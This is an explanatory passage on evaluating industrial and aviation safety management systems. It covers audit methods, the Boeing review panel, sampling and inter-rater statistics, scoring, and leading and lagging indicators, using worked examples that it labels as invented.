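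KP3's traffic lights still depended partly on how companies answered the inspectors' questions. The programme also concentrated on safety-critical equipment, although its own report warned that degraded utility systems could affect that equipment in a major accident. When HSE followed up in 2009, SHP reported that the condition of plant had made good progress but that there was more work to do.

### Checking one kind of evidence against another

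Evaluators compare different kinds of evidence because each has a different weakness. In STATAS, auditors use what they hear in interviews to decide which documents to ask for, and they also carry out inspections. They interview a "horizontal slice" of managers who set policy and standards, and a "vertical slice" that runs down to the operators and fitters who do the work. They then check the managers' claims with the fitters. If a manager says that a second person checks every repaired joint, the auditor asks a fitter, "Who checked the last one?" If the two accounts conflict, the auditor looks for the record of that check to help determine who is right.

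Hurst and Ratcliffe based the STATAS questions on studies of accidents. HSE researchers had classified 921 pipework failures and 230 vessel failures by their direct cause, the stage of the plant's life at which the fault began, and the kind of check that should have caught it. Eight combinations of stage and check accounted for more than 80% of the failure rate for both pipework and vessels, and STATAS has 40 to 80 questions on each combination. One set, for example, covers hazard studies during design, because 29% of the failure rate for vessels came from design faults that such studies had not caught. Accident data is a better basis for the questions than a committee's idea of good management, but in 1993 HSE had not yet collected the data needed to verify the method.

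An auditor can also follow one hazard through the system. For example, the auditor finds the mechanic's report about the wrench overdue for calibration, reads the risk assessment, and sees that the airline closed the case after deciding to check every wrench in the store. The auditor then goes to the store and reads the calibration labels. This last step is easy to skip, but a case can be closed without anyone having checked the wrenches.

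To find hazards that nobody reported, the auditor has to start with something that happened on the plant and look for the paperwork it should have produced, because tracing a report forward cannot reveal them. At Buncefield, an auditor could have looked for times when petrol was flowing into a tank but the level reading stayed flat, and then checked the defect log for those dates.

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that factory workers had opened the plug during a repair, that nobody had made the required record, and that the bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. An auditor who sampled Boeing's removal records could have found every one in order and still missed this removal, because it had no record.

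Arriving unannounced helps prevent staging, especially of things that managers could change overnight, such as blocked exits or missing permits. It does little for records that go back years. It also risks arriving when the people the auditor needs are on leave. Surprise is nearly impossible on an offshore platform, because the inspector needs a seat on a helicopter. STATAS auditors did not attempt surprise visits and instead made a preliminary visit to explain the method and agree on whom to interview. A reasonable compromise is to announce the date but choose the tank, the shift and the records on arrival.

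### Following one recent change

Management of change is a good process to examine with all these techniques because a change has a definite date and should have left traces in nearly every part of the SMS. Serious accidents also often begin with a change. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the companies involved had made late changes to the well's design, and Hollinger and colleagues note that they seem to have made key decisions without a formal risk analysis.

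The evaluator first picks a change, using purchase orders, contractors' invoices and old staff lists. These are better sources than the company's register of changes, which will not include a change that bypassed the process.

Suppose the evaluator finds an invoice for a high-level switch that a fuel depot installed on 20 May. The switch is a different model from the old one, and it works only if a padlock holds its test lever horizontal. The dates and answers in this example are invented, but the switch resembles the one installed at Buncefield in 2004.

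| What the evaluator checks | Paper system | Working system |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An engineer filled in the form when an audit was approaching | The buyer noticed the new model number and would not order it without a form |
| Risk assessment | Copied from a pump replacement; covers trips and manual lifting | Identifies that the switch will not work if the lever drops |
| Sign-off against date of change | Signed 3 June, two weeks after installation | Signed 12 May, eight days before installation |
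| Follow-up | "Update test procedure" marked complete; the procedure still describes the old switch | New procedure issued before the first test; a supervisor checked the padlock a month later |
| Knowledge of those affected | The technician thinks the padlock prevents tampering | The technician explains what happens without the padlock |

Comparing the two dates takes a minute, and the result is hard to dispute. A late signature is sometimes justified, however. A depot that discovers a dead switch on a Saturday may be right to replace it at once and complete the assessment on Monday. A sensible procedure allows for this, names who can authorise it and sets a deadline for the assessment. The evaluator should worry if half of the year's changes were emergencies. People can type any date on a form, so it is also worth checking the file's creation date.

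The technician's answer is the most informative of the five, because the paperwork was meant to get that knowledge to the person holding the padlock. Asking the technician is also the check that an evaluator cannot make from a desk.

An evaluator can also ask to see a change that the risk assessment stopped or altered. If 200 changes have gone through the process and none was stopped or altered, the risks are probably not really being assessed, unless the engineers' proposals were exceptionally good.

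Changes to the organisation need the same checks, though fewer of them can be traced through invoices. The FNCA form includes questions about significant reorganisations over the past decade, how staff learned of them and whether any mattered for safety. A company may not see merging two maintenance teams as a change that needs a risk assessment, even if the only person who understood a particular valve leaves as a result.

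### The expert panel on Boeing

After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture and SMS. The review also covered the arrangement under which a unit of over 1,000 Boeing employees certifies some of the company's work on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A panel of experts worked from March 2023 to February 2024, and its findings appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

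The panel split into three teams. One read Boeing's documents, which came to more than 4,000 pages and over 100 policies and procedures. Another analysed seven existing surveys by Boeing and two of its unions. The third conducted more than 250 interviews over 11 weeks, each lasting at least an hour, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from line workers to a board member. The panel met Boeing employees at six of the company's locations. It made 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

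The teams' results differed. In 2020 the FAA had accepted the SMS of Boeing's airliner business as meeting the intent of Annex 19, and the panel agreed that the procedures reflected ICAO's framework. But in the interviews and union surveys, many employees did not demonstrate knowledge of the SMS, its purpose or its procedures. The documents partly explain this. The panel thought Boeing had written them to comply with the requirements rather than to tell ordinary employees what to do. When Boeing revised its main SMS manual, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

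If employees don't know SMS terms, though, that is fairly weak evidence that the system exists only on paper. A machinist who stops work over a cracked part is managing risk even if he has never heard of safety risk management. The panel accepted that employees could play their part without using the terms, and found that some could point to daily activities that fitted the concepts.

The panel's findings about specific processes are more convincing. Boeing preferred that employees report concerns through Speak Up, an online portal launched in 2019. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Those reports did not consistently reach the SMS, and the panel could not verify that managers dealt with them systematically. An evaluator who looked only at the portal would have badly misjudged how many concerns employees were raising. Boeing had also assigned new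 supervisors to some of the engineers who certify its work, to protect the engineers' independence. Some of these engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisor and still reported to the old one, and the written procedures still described the old structure.

The panel also looked at material that Boeing had not written for safety evaluators. It calculated from the company's 2023 notice to shareholders that product safety made up about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022. The panel also asked Boeing for measures of whether the changes to the certification unit were working, and Boeing did not provide any. The panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring the changes, which seems fair after a direct request, although the lack of data could have other explanations.

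The panel reported weaknesses in its interviews. Boeing arranged the logistics, and some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. Some panel members thought that employees treated the conversations as an audit. Any effect probably made the answers more favourable to Boeing, so the critical findings are hard to dismiss on these grounds. A bigger problem is that the panel wrote of "many" employees or "a majority" without giving counts. It also did not set out to test products or investigate particular accidents, so it could establish confusion about the SMS but could not measure the effect on the aircraft.

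In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA itself and two for both.

### What safety culture surveys and interviews add

A survey reaches far more people than an evaluator could interview, and employees may write anonymously what they would not tell an inspector. Evaluators can also repeat a survey to see whether trust is rising or falling, though interviews are better for finding out why.

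In January 2025, SM ICG published a paper that connects its evaluation tool to a separate set of questions about safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits that affect how people deal with risk. The questions cover six characteristics: commitment, fairness in dealing with unsafe acts, information, awareness, adaptability and behaviour. Most come in pairs, one for managers and one for the workforce. For example, managers explain how they judge whether their safety communication works, and workers say how effective they find it. Another question is whether people deviate from procedures and whether managers know. If a manager says "never" but six mechanics describe the same shortcut, an evaluator learns more from comparing the answers than from any one of them.

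SM ICG (2025) suggests using the results of each kind of evaluation to guide the other. An inspector can read any earlier culture survey before the visit. If mechanics at one base said they did not trust the reporting system, the inspector can count the reports from that base and talk to its night shift. Someone running a culture survey can likewise take a puzzling answer to the safety manager and ask to see the process behind it. SM ICG links questions about the risks of business decisions and daily work to management of change, so a worker's account of an unexpected new hazard could lead the inspector to a change that nobody assessed.

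According to the paper, safety culture is hard to measure because answers are subjective and vary between countries and between occupations within the same company. SM ICG hopes to make the evaluation more objective by connecting it to indicators such as survey results and reported incidents. But survey results are still opinions, and the number of reported incidents depends on how willing people are to report, which is part of the culture being evaluated. A survey is most useful for deciding where to look, since it cannot establish that equipment such as a valve works.

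### Deep dives into one accident scenario

Most audits examine the SMS one element at a time, for example training, then maintenance, then management of change. In a deep dive audit, the evaluator instead picks a particular accident, such as a tank overflowing, and checks everything that should prevent it. Ellison (2015), in *Process safety management and the deep dive audit*, argues that accidents usually happen when several controls fail together, and that auditors may miss the combination if they examine each element separately.

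The audit Ellison describes takes about three days, compared with up to three weeks for an audit of every element. On the first day, the auditors use the site's own hazard studies to list the possible major accidents, and choose a few. On the second, they check that each barrier against those accidents has the right design, is in place and works, and that the people responsible understand it. This includes a walk around the plant to look at the equipment and talk to operators. The third day is for further checks and feedback. Ellison recommends two assessors, one with a background in operations and management systems and the other in engineering.

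At Buncefield, auditors doing a deep dive into an overflow would have gone to the level gauge, the alarms, the independent switch and the stop button, with the supervisors beside them. They would very likely have found at least one of the faults. Ellison's list of common findings includes similarly concrete problems, such as alarms that someone has switched off and electrical equipment unsuitable for places where gas may be present.

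He works for ABB Consulting, which sells these audits, and he does not report how often each problem turned up or compare the two methods at the same sites. If auditors choose scenarios on the first day from the site's own hazard studies, they will also not investigate any accident that those studies overlooked.

Ellison suggests extrapolating from the chosen scenarios to the wider system, which is more reliable for problems than for successes. If nobody has tested the switch on one tank, the testing programme probably has a general problem, but a working switch is better evidence about that tank than about the other 20. Ellison presents the deep dive as an addition to the full audit, and both seem necessary, since an audit of a few scenarios could easily miss a reporting system that nobody trusts.

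### What inspectors need to know

Inspectors need more skill to use these methods than to complete a checklist. SM ICG's *Guide to the Safety Management System Inspector Competency Assessment Tool* (2024) treats systems thinking and risk management as the two most important skills for evaluating an SMS. Systems thinking means understanding how the parts of a management system affect one another.

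A trainee demonstrates both skills while taking part in a real evaluation, with an experienced evaluator watching. The evaluator notes which expected behaviours were unsatisfactory or missing, and a spreadsheet converts these notes into ratings from 1 to 5. To pass, the trainee must average at least 2 for each skill, and no more than a fifth of the behaviours under either skill may be rated 2 or below. Authorities can pass a trainee who has some weaknesses if they arrange further training.

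The tool does not cover an inspector's other skills, which are assessed separately, but technical knowledge matters a great deal in practice. An inspector with an excellent grasp of systems might read the depot's change form, compare the dates and interview the technician, and still not realise that the lever on the switch could drop. In KP3, HSE addressed this by sending two specialists with every team.

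## Sample sizes, assessor agreement and scoring

An evaluator rarely has time to read every record, and a clean result from a small sample establishes less than most people expect. Suppose the technicians at a fuel depot must test a tank's high-level switch before each delivery, but skip the test for a proportion p of deliveries. The chance that they did the test before any one delivery is 1 − p. If the evaluator picks n deliveries at random, and one lapse does not make another more likely, the chance of seeing no lapse is:

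(1 − p)ⁿ

If a depot skips one test in 20, ten sampled records will all be in order 60% of the time. An evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing a sample size n large enough that a depot skipping a proportion p of its tests would be unlikely to produce a clean sample. Evaluators usually accept a 5% chance of this, which requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Allowing one lapse adds np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the left side of the first inequality, so a larger sample is needed.

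| Skip rate to rule out | Records needed if none may show a lapse | Records needed if one may |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

For a clean sample, dividing three by the skip rate gives nearly the same answer.

Evaluators call this 95% confidence, meaning that a depot skipping 5% or more of its tests would produce 59 clean records less than one time in 20. The chance that this particular depot skips fewer than 5% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how common bad depots are.

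Requiring a sample with no lapses can fail good sites. A depot that skips only 1% of its tests has a 45% chance of failing a check of 59 records. If the evaluator checks 93 records and allows one lapse, the same depot has a 24% chance of failing. The evaluator must choose the rule in advance. Starting with 59 records and extending the sample to 93 only after finding a lapse raises the chance of passing a depot that skips 5% of its tests from 5% to about 7.5%. Under either rule, someone should still find out why technicians skipped any test found missing.

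When there are few records, a smaller sample is enough. If the depot had only 100 deliveries last year, 45 clean records would rule out five or more skipped tests. The formula doesn't determine what skip rate is tolerable, because that depends on the task. Missing one in 20 hardly matters for safety newsletters but might for switch tests.

### When the formula fails

The calculation assumes that the evaluator draws the records at random. If the depot's manager picks them, the evaluator may learn nothing about the depot's other records from finding 299 clean ones.

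Lapses also tend to cluster. If a company has 20 equally busy depots and one never tests its switches, the company skips 5% of its tests. An evaluator who reads 20 records at each of three depots has a 17 in 20 chance (85%) of missing the bad depot, even though the total sample of 60 seems to meet the 5% standard. Reading three records from every depot also gives a sample of 60 and is certain to include the bad one. The same reasoning applies to shifts, contractors and weekends.

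Some lapses, like the unrecorded removal of Boeing's door plug, leave no record to sample. At the depot, the evaluator should draw the sample from the delivery log and ask for the matching test sheets, so that a missing sheet counts as a lapse. False records are harder to detect. If the evaluator can recognise only half of the sheets that technicians filled in without doing the test, ruling out a 5% rate of such sheets takes 119 records instead of 59.

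A control that is almost never used, such as an emergency evacuation, may have no history, so the evaluator has to ask for a drill. But by the formula, one successful drill rules out only a failure rate above 95%, and no site will evacuate 29 times for an audit. A drill is still worth holding because the evaluator can also see how long the operator hesitated, whether the night shift heard the alarm, and who did not know where to go. For parts that are easily tested on their own, such as the alarm and the radios, the site can build up a longer record.

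### Whether two assessors would agree

Sampling theory also depends on assessors agreeing about what counts as a lapse. One assessor may treat a signature that is two days late as a failure, while another treats it as slow paperwork. A rating of "suitable" or "effective" leaves far more room for disagreement.

Simple percentages exaggerate agreement. Suppose two auditors each pass 90 of 100 items. Even if they rated at random, they would agree on about 82, because both pass nearly everything. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the auditors achieved:

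kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these auditors agree on 86 items, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.22. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the level of chance gives 0, and a negative value means they agreed less often than chance. Weighted kappa, for scales with several levels, gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

Bigelow and Robson (2005), in *Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments*, found little research on whether safety auditors agree. In the most worrying study they describe, by Dyjack and colleagues (2003), two auditors agreed poorly even though both had helped design the audit tool, held doctorates and had more than 15 years' experience. They spent a day at each of four workplaces and rated 102 clauses from 0 ("absence") to 5 ("state of the art"). Weighted kappa ranged from 0.12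 to 0.28 across the sites, whereas researchers generally look for a reliability of about 0.70 in their own instruments.

The two auditors' disagreements did not cancel out when averaged over 102 clauses either. One auditor's average score was 0.40 points higher at one site, and the other's was 0.47 points higher at another, so neither was consistently stricter. Dyjack and colleagues suspected that a day was too short for the audit and that the six-point scale caused problems. They had also stopped the auditors from conferring, which auditors normally do.

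In 2000, Kuusisto compared his own ratings with those of other people using the same tools. His agreement with local evaluators at six American workplaces was poor to moderate, with weighted kappa between −0.03 and 0.46. With his own students, at three Finnish companies, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.83. He then wrote a new tool and tried the final version at one company, where kappa was 0.38 to 0.58. He agreed most with the managing director, who was also the safety manager, and least with the employees' safety representative. One company is too few to generalise from, but disagreement between raters can reflect differences in what each of them sees of the work.

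Two studies of audits at high-hazard sites report high agreement between auditors, but much of it could be due to chance. At an ammonia storage facility, two auditors scored 51 topics from 0 to 10, and 85% of their scores were within a point of each other. Auditors who gave every topic a 6, 7 or 8 at random would be that close 78% of the time. At eight Dutch chemical companies, two auditors never differed by more than one point on a four-level scale from 0 to 3, where random scores would be within a point of each other 62.5% of the time. Bigelow and Robson note that neither study included a formal test of reliability, so these results cannot be compared with the kappa values.

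Newer studies from other fields suggest that agreement between assessors depends on the type of question. In *Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit*, three auditors reviewed records from chiropractic teaching clinics. They agreed on 82% of ratings for objective items (kappa 0.59) and 70% for subjective ones (kappa 0.44). When they repeated their own subjective ratings, they gave the same answer 82% of the time. In a very small trial of a food safety audit, reported in *Enhancing Food Safety and Infection Control in Mass Foodservice Operations*, two auditors gave matching answers to six of nine yes-or-no questions but only three of eight questions with a scale.

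If the same holds for safety management systems, inspectors will agree most about whether an item is present and least about whether it is effective. With a tool made up of questions like "Is there a written test procedure?", inspectors would give consistent answers but learn very little about whether the system works in practice.

Revising the questions can help assessors agree. *Testing and Iterative Improvement of the CEN ISO/TS 82304-2 Health App Quality* describes three rounds of testing in which several organisations assessed health apps with the same 69 questions. Median agreement, on a statistic similar to kappa, rose from 0.54 to 0.63 and then 0.67. The share of questions with poor agreement fell from 32% to 7% after the first round and barely changed after that.

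To keep ratings consistent, SM ICG recommends that a team carry out the evaluation. It also recommends that authorities train inspectors on real SMS documents and events, review completed evaluations for inconsistencies and observe inspectors at work. A team should produce more consistent ratings than one person, but a single agreed rating hides any disagreement. Team members can guard against this by each writing down a rating before the discussion.

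Bigelow and Robson think disagreement between assessors is tolerable in a first diagnosis, where the aim is to find things to fix. It is more serious when an audit decides who gets a certificate, or when ratings by different auditors over the years appear to show progress.

### Whether a better score means a safer site

Even perfect agreement between auditors doesn't show that they are measuring the right thing. One test is whether an audit covers what it should. Robson, Macdonald and colleagues (2010) compared five organisations' audit documents with a Canadian safety management standard in *Something might be missing from occupational health and safety audits*, and found 74% of the standard's content at least partly represented. A harder test is whether organisations with better scores have fewer injuries.

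The largest study here, *Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data* (2017), used audits of 1,240 Ontario firms between 2007 and 2010. The audit had 122 items covering 17 elements of safety management. The items within each element were highly consistent, with a coefficient of at least 0.83 out of 1, meaning that a firm that passed one item in an element tended to pass the others. However, the researchers could not establish that the scores predicted the firms' later injury compensation claims.

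Another possible explanation is that firms with poor scores fixed their problems, which would weaken the link between a bad audit and later claims. Claims also mostly reflect ordinary injuries, so the study is weak evidence about audits meant to prevent explosions, which are too rare to count this way. Still, anyone who wants to use audit scores as a leading measure, one that tracks whether risk controls are working, should first have data showing that the scores predict outcomes.

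Smaller studies have had mixed results. PRIMA, an audit method for chemical sites that HSE helped develop, was tried at six sites in four countries. Its scores correlated strongly with the accidents that workers reported in a questionnaire, but not with the companies' records of lost-time injuries or leaks. The companies had not defined those records consistently, so it is hard to know which result to believe. In a study of eleven companies, those with fewer accidents scored higher in seven of ten comparisons, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in six.

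Eisner and Leger compared ratings from the International Safety Rating system, a commercial audit that awards up to five stars, with fatality and injury rates at 33 work sites in South African mines for 1985 and 1986. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.07 and none was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real relationship. Stronger evidence against the system is that 58% of mines had five stars in 1986, although several five-star mines regularly had multiple deaths a year.

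According to Bigelow and Robson, a mine could earn 260 points in the audit for setting standards and having procedures to maintain them, but only 40 for complying with the rules while auditors watched. The audit also missed major mining hazards, although it covered minor ones in detail.

### Turning ratings into a score

Allford (2015), in *Internal auditing of process safety*, surveyed people involved in process safety audits, nearly all at multinational companies, and received 82 responses. About 57% said their business scored its audits. Scores let head office follow one site over time and compare it with others, and some businesses publish league tables. Allford warns that a score can hide major hazards, particularly in a general audit that also covers everyday safety.

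SM ICG recommends against scoring and warns that it may encourage behaviour that undermines a good safety culture. If an authority insists on scoring, SM ICG recommends a non-linear scale that gives disproportionately more points to an effective process, to encourage organisations to aim for that stage. It says the score should serve as a benchmark and never as a pass mark.

An average score can easily hide a failure, as an invented example shows. An evaluator scores ten processes at each of two fuel depots, giving 1 point for present, 2 for suitable, 3 for operating and 4 for effective. At depot A, all ten processes are operating. At depot B, eight are operating and one, safety communication, is effective. The tenth, testing the overflow switch, has a good written procedure, but nobody has done the test since March. That process scores only 2, yet both depots average 3.

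| Method | Depot A | Depot B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average with points of 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Simple average, switch test counted three times | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Lowest rating | Operating | Suitable |
| Written profile | All processes in use, none yet shown to be effective | Overflow switch untested since March; other processes in use |

The simple average is the same because depot B's good communication makes up for its missing tests. This happens partly because an unused procedure still gets half marks for being well written. SM ICG's non-linear scale makes the problem worse, because its extra reward for communication puts depot B ahead. Counting the switch test three times lowers depot B's score by only 0.2 points, less than half of the largest gap between Dyjack's two auditors at the same site.

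A minimum rule gives the whole site the lowest rating that any of its items received, so it catches the switch. However, it cannot distinguish a site with one weak process from a site with 20, and it is very sensitive to mistakes. If an evaluator has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a low rating to each of 40 items, a site with no real weakness has an 87% chance of receiving at least one low rating. The rule works better on a short list of critical controls, with a second evaluator checking any failure.

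Minimum-score rules also depend on honest ratings. The South African mines needed at least 90% in every element for five stars. Eisner and Leger thought this standard was close to perfection. They suspected, but could not prove, that so many mines met it because the auditing was biased.

Some schemes combine the two methods. When SM ICG assesses trainee inspectors, it requires a minimum average and allows no more than a fifth of ratings to be low, so that a few strengths cannot make up for many weaknesses. Depot B would still pass the one-fifth limit, because only one of its ten processes is rated low. Assessors therefore also need to consider which process has failed.

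A written profile can answer that question directly. The *SMS Effectiveness Assessment Tool* (2025) from GACA, the Saudi aviation regulator, has four tick boxes for each item, with space for comments and for how the organisation achieves it. The sample summary from SM ICG describes the SMS as a whole, each of its four components, and human factors. But a summary by component can hide a failure too. Depot B's risk management might be rated "operating" overall, with the switch mentioned only in the comments. The profile should therefore begin by naming any critical control that is not working.

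Profiles take longer to write and read than scores, and a head office cannot easily use them to rank 300 sites. One compromise is to report a few separate scores. *Institutionalisation, capability and effectiveness of aviation safety management systems* presents a self-assessment that scores how far a company has designed and implemented its processes, how capable its managers are of running them, and how effective the results are in employees' view. A company that scores high on design and implementation but low on effectiveness has good reason to suspect that its system exists mainly on paper, and a combined average would hide that difference.

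## Showing that the system reduces risk

Fewer accidents would be the obvious evidence that a safety management system works. A large company has enough ordinary injuries to look for a trend, but too few tank explosions to do the same, because even a badly run depot will probably get through any given year without one.

### How little a clean record establishes

Suppose major accidents happen independently at a plant, at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of having none in n years is:

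e^(−λn)

Setting this equal to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives an upper limit on λ of −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which is the same shortcut as for sampled records.

Twenty years without a major accident rule out only rates above 0.15 a year, or about one accident every seven years, which no regulator would tolerate. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a major accident, far longer than any plant has operated.

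An industry can pool its records, since 1,000 plants running for 30 years also provide 30,000 plant-years. But the result describes the average plant, and a few very bad plants may not noticeably change that average. The plants will also have aged and changed owners, so the rate is unlikely to have stayed constant. A single accident raises the requirement to about 47,000 plant-years.

Showing that an SMS reduces the rate of major accidents is harder still, because it requires a comparison. Suppose an SMS halves the rate from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 20,000. Researchers would need about 450,000 plant-years with an SMS and as many without one to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. They would expect roughly 23 accidents with an SMS and 45 without.

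Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, describes a "zoom effect". A regulator can calculate a meaningful fatality rate for a whole industry, but a manager at one site may go years without a death and has to count something more frequent. Hopkins adds that one accident doesn't show that safety is deteriorating. It can still be strong evidence against a claimed accident rate. If a plant's true rate were 1 in 10,000 a year, it would have only a 0.2% chance of an accident in 20 years. This reasoning doesn't hold if the evaluator chose the plant because it had an accident, since about two in every 1,000 such plants would have one in that time.

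### Why injury rates do not fill the gap

Many companies have used injury rates to judge overall safety. According to Hopkins, most injuries and deaths come from hazards such as falls, vehicles and electric shocks, which may have little to do with the substances a plant processes. Injury rates mostly reflect how well a company manages these everyday hazards. Airlines know that workplace injuries and crashes are separate risks, and nobody would estimate the risk of a crash from back injuries among baggage handlers. Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, had an excellent record on lost-time injuries (those that keep people off work) but managed its major hazards poorly. An explosion there in 1998 killed two workers.

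Part of the confusion comes from a triangle that Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance man, published in 1931. It shows a few serious accidents at the top and many minor ones at the bottom. Hopkins cites the safety researcher Andrew Hale, who argued that many people have misread the triangle to mean that minor accidents are precursors of major ones. Some are, but others are unrelated. For example, installing a handrail to prevent sprained ankles does not prevent a tank from overflowing.

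Elliott and colleagues (2008) studied a range of American industries and found only weak evidence that companies' injury rates predicted major accidents, according to *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), published by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

A low injury rate can also be misleading if managers are rewarded for it. In their account of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, Hollinger and colleagues write that management measured and rewarded personal safety but did not focus enough on controlling systemic risk.

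Leaks and small fires are better to count because they come from the same hazards as major accidents and can be frequent enough to calculate a rate. BP's Texas City refinery had several hundred leaks in one year. But a count of leaks is useful only if staff report them and the company doesn't change its definition of a leak.

### Pairing leading and lagging measures

The best-known British guide to such measures is *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254, 2006), which HSE wrote with the Chemical Industries Association and still offers. The guide recommends pairing leading and lagging measures for each important risk control, which it calls "dual assurance". The leading measure tracks whether people are doing what the control requires, and the lagging measure counts the times the control failed to deliver the intended outcome.

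HSE tells companies to identify the accidents that could happen and then the controls against them. For each control, they describe what success would look like and choose a lagging measure to show whether they are achieving it. Then they pick out the few actions that must go right and choose leading measures for those. The guide's worked example is a chemical storage site with 160 tanks, and it allows one lagging measure and at most two leading ones for each control.

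The table follows the guide's example for instruments and alarms. The tolerances and the details of the response are invented.

| Step | Instruments and alarms at a storage depot |
|---|---|
| Intended outcome | Instruments and alarms correctly show when conditions exceed safe limits |
| Critical actions | Test and calibrate each one; repair faults on time |
| Lagging measure | Number that fail to work as designed, in use or during a test |
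| Leading measures | Percentage of tests done on schedule; percentage of repairs done on schedule |
| Tolerance | No late tests; no more than 5% of repairs late |
| Response to a breach | Stop filling the tank until the test or repair is done; find out why it was late; check for the same problem elsewhere |

HSE considered counting overfilled tanks as the lagging measure but preferred to count every failed instrument or alarm. This is sensible, because when an alarm fails while the tank is half empty, the depot learns of the fault without an overfill.

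The tolerance is the point at which senior managers hear about a problem. HSE wants the management team to set it, rather than the person responsible for the work, so that managers decide when they will intervene. Suppose 20 tests are due in March and technicians complete 19. The 95% completion rate breaches a tolerance of zero missed tests. The manager finds that the missed test was on a high-level alarm and that the only technician trained to do it was on leave. The depot stops filling the tank, brings in someone to do the test and trains a second technician. If the test shows that the alarm has failed, the lagging measure goes up by one, and HSE expects a separate investigation into the cause.

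If the leading measures are on target but the lagging measure is poor, HSE concludes that the control is probably ineffective. If the leading measures are poor but the lagging measure is good, HSE thinks the company is probably measuring something too far removed from the control, such as induction training rather than competence at a particular task.

That second explanation is too favourable for instruments and alarms, because the lagging measure includes failures found during tests, and a depot that stops testing will find fewer of them. Before choosing a different leading measure, managers should check that the good result isn't just due to a lack of testing.

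Paired measures still depend on accurate records. Both could have looked good at Buncefield, where the independent switch had periodic tests and the gauge failures were missing from the defect log.

HSE is also inconsistent about which measures are leading. Its formal definition makes a failure found during a routine check a leading measure, but its example for instruments and alarms treats the same failure as lagging. Hopkins resolves this by separating safety activities, failures that those activities uncover, and failures in normal use. He thinks the labels matter much less than whether the events are frequent enough to measure. Using his categories, a depot could report that it did 19 of 20 tests, that two alarms failed during them and that one failed in use. A manager who saw only the 95% completion rate would not know that more than a tenth of the alarms tested did not work.

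### Turning audit results into accident frequencies

Measures like these show whether one control is working, but engineers need a model to estimate how much safer it makes the plant. They usually start with generic failure rates, such as how often a pressure vessel ruptures at an average plant. Milazzo (2008) points out that these rates leave out management factors such as training and maintenance. Two depots with identical tanks would get the same estimate even if only one tested its alarms.

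The PRIMA audit method came out of research into correcting this. The basic adjustment is:

adjusted frequency = generic frequency × M

M is a factor based on the audit. It is below 1 if the site's management is better than average and above 1 if it is worse.

A more detailed version would adjust each cause of failure separately. Besides the 29% of the failure rate for vessels that came from design faults missed by hazard studies, Hurst and Ratcliffe attributed 24% to faults in normal operation that a review of human factors, such as how operators do their tasks, could have prevented. Suppose an audit finds good hazard studies but no human factors review, and the auditors decide that this makes the second group of failures five times as likely. The overall factor is then:

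M = 0.29 × 1 + 0.24 × 5 + 0.47 × 1 = 1.96

A generic rate of 1 in 100,000 a year would become roughly 2 in 100,000. The 29% and 24% come from HSE's accident data, but the factor of five is invented. M would be 1.24 if the auditors had chosen two and 3.16 if they had chosen ten.

ARAMIS, a European research project that began in 2002, applied the adjustment to safety barriers, such as an overflow switch. Duijm describes software, based on this idea, that links each type of barrier to several management issues. An assessor rates how well the site handles those issues, and the software calculates how likely the barrier is to fail when needed.

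A simple formula can illustrate this kind of adjustment. Suppose a barrier is designed to fail once in 10^L demands, and poor management takes away a fraction d of L. The chance that the barrier fails when needed becomes:

P = 10^(−L(1 − d))

In a hypothetical tank, the level gauge lets the liquid rise to the overflow switch once every ten years. The switch has a design failure rate of one in 100 demands, so L is 2.

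| Management rating | d | Switch fails when needed | Tank overflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 0 | 1 in 100 | Once in 1,000 years |
| Some weaknesses | 0.25 | 1 in 32 | Once in about 320 years |
| Serious weaknesses | 0.5 | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years |

The auditors' choice of d changes the answer tenfold, and there is little evidence to guide it. Accident data can show which kinds of fault cause failures, but not how much more often those failures happen at badly managed sites. To find that out, researchers would need to follow well-managed and badly managed sites and compare their failure rates. The six-site trial of PRIMA is discouraging because recorded leaks did not correlate with audit scores, and leaks are the events whose frequency the adjustment is supposed to correct. Because the companies' records were poor, this result doesn't refute the method, but it doesn't support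 any particular value of M either.

The model also has to allow for barriers that fail together. If bad management makes each of two barriers ten times as likely to fail, an accident that requires both to fail becomes 100 times as likely. That calculation still assumes that the barriers otherwise fail independently, but if one contractor maintains both the gauge and the switch, one misunderstanding could disable both.

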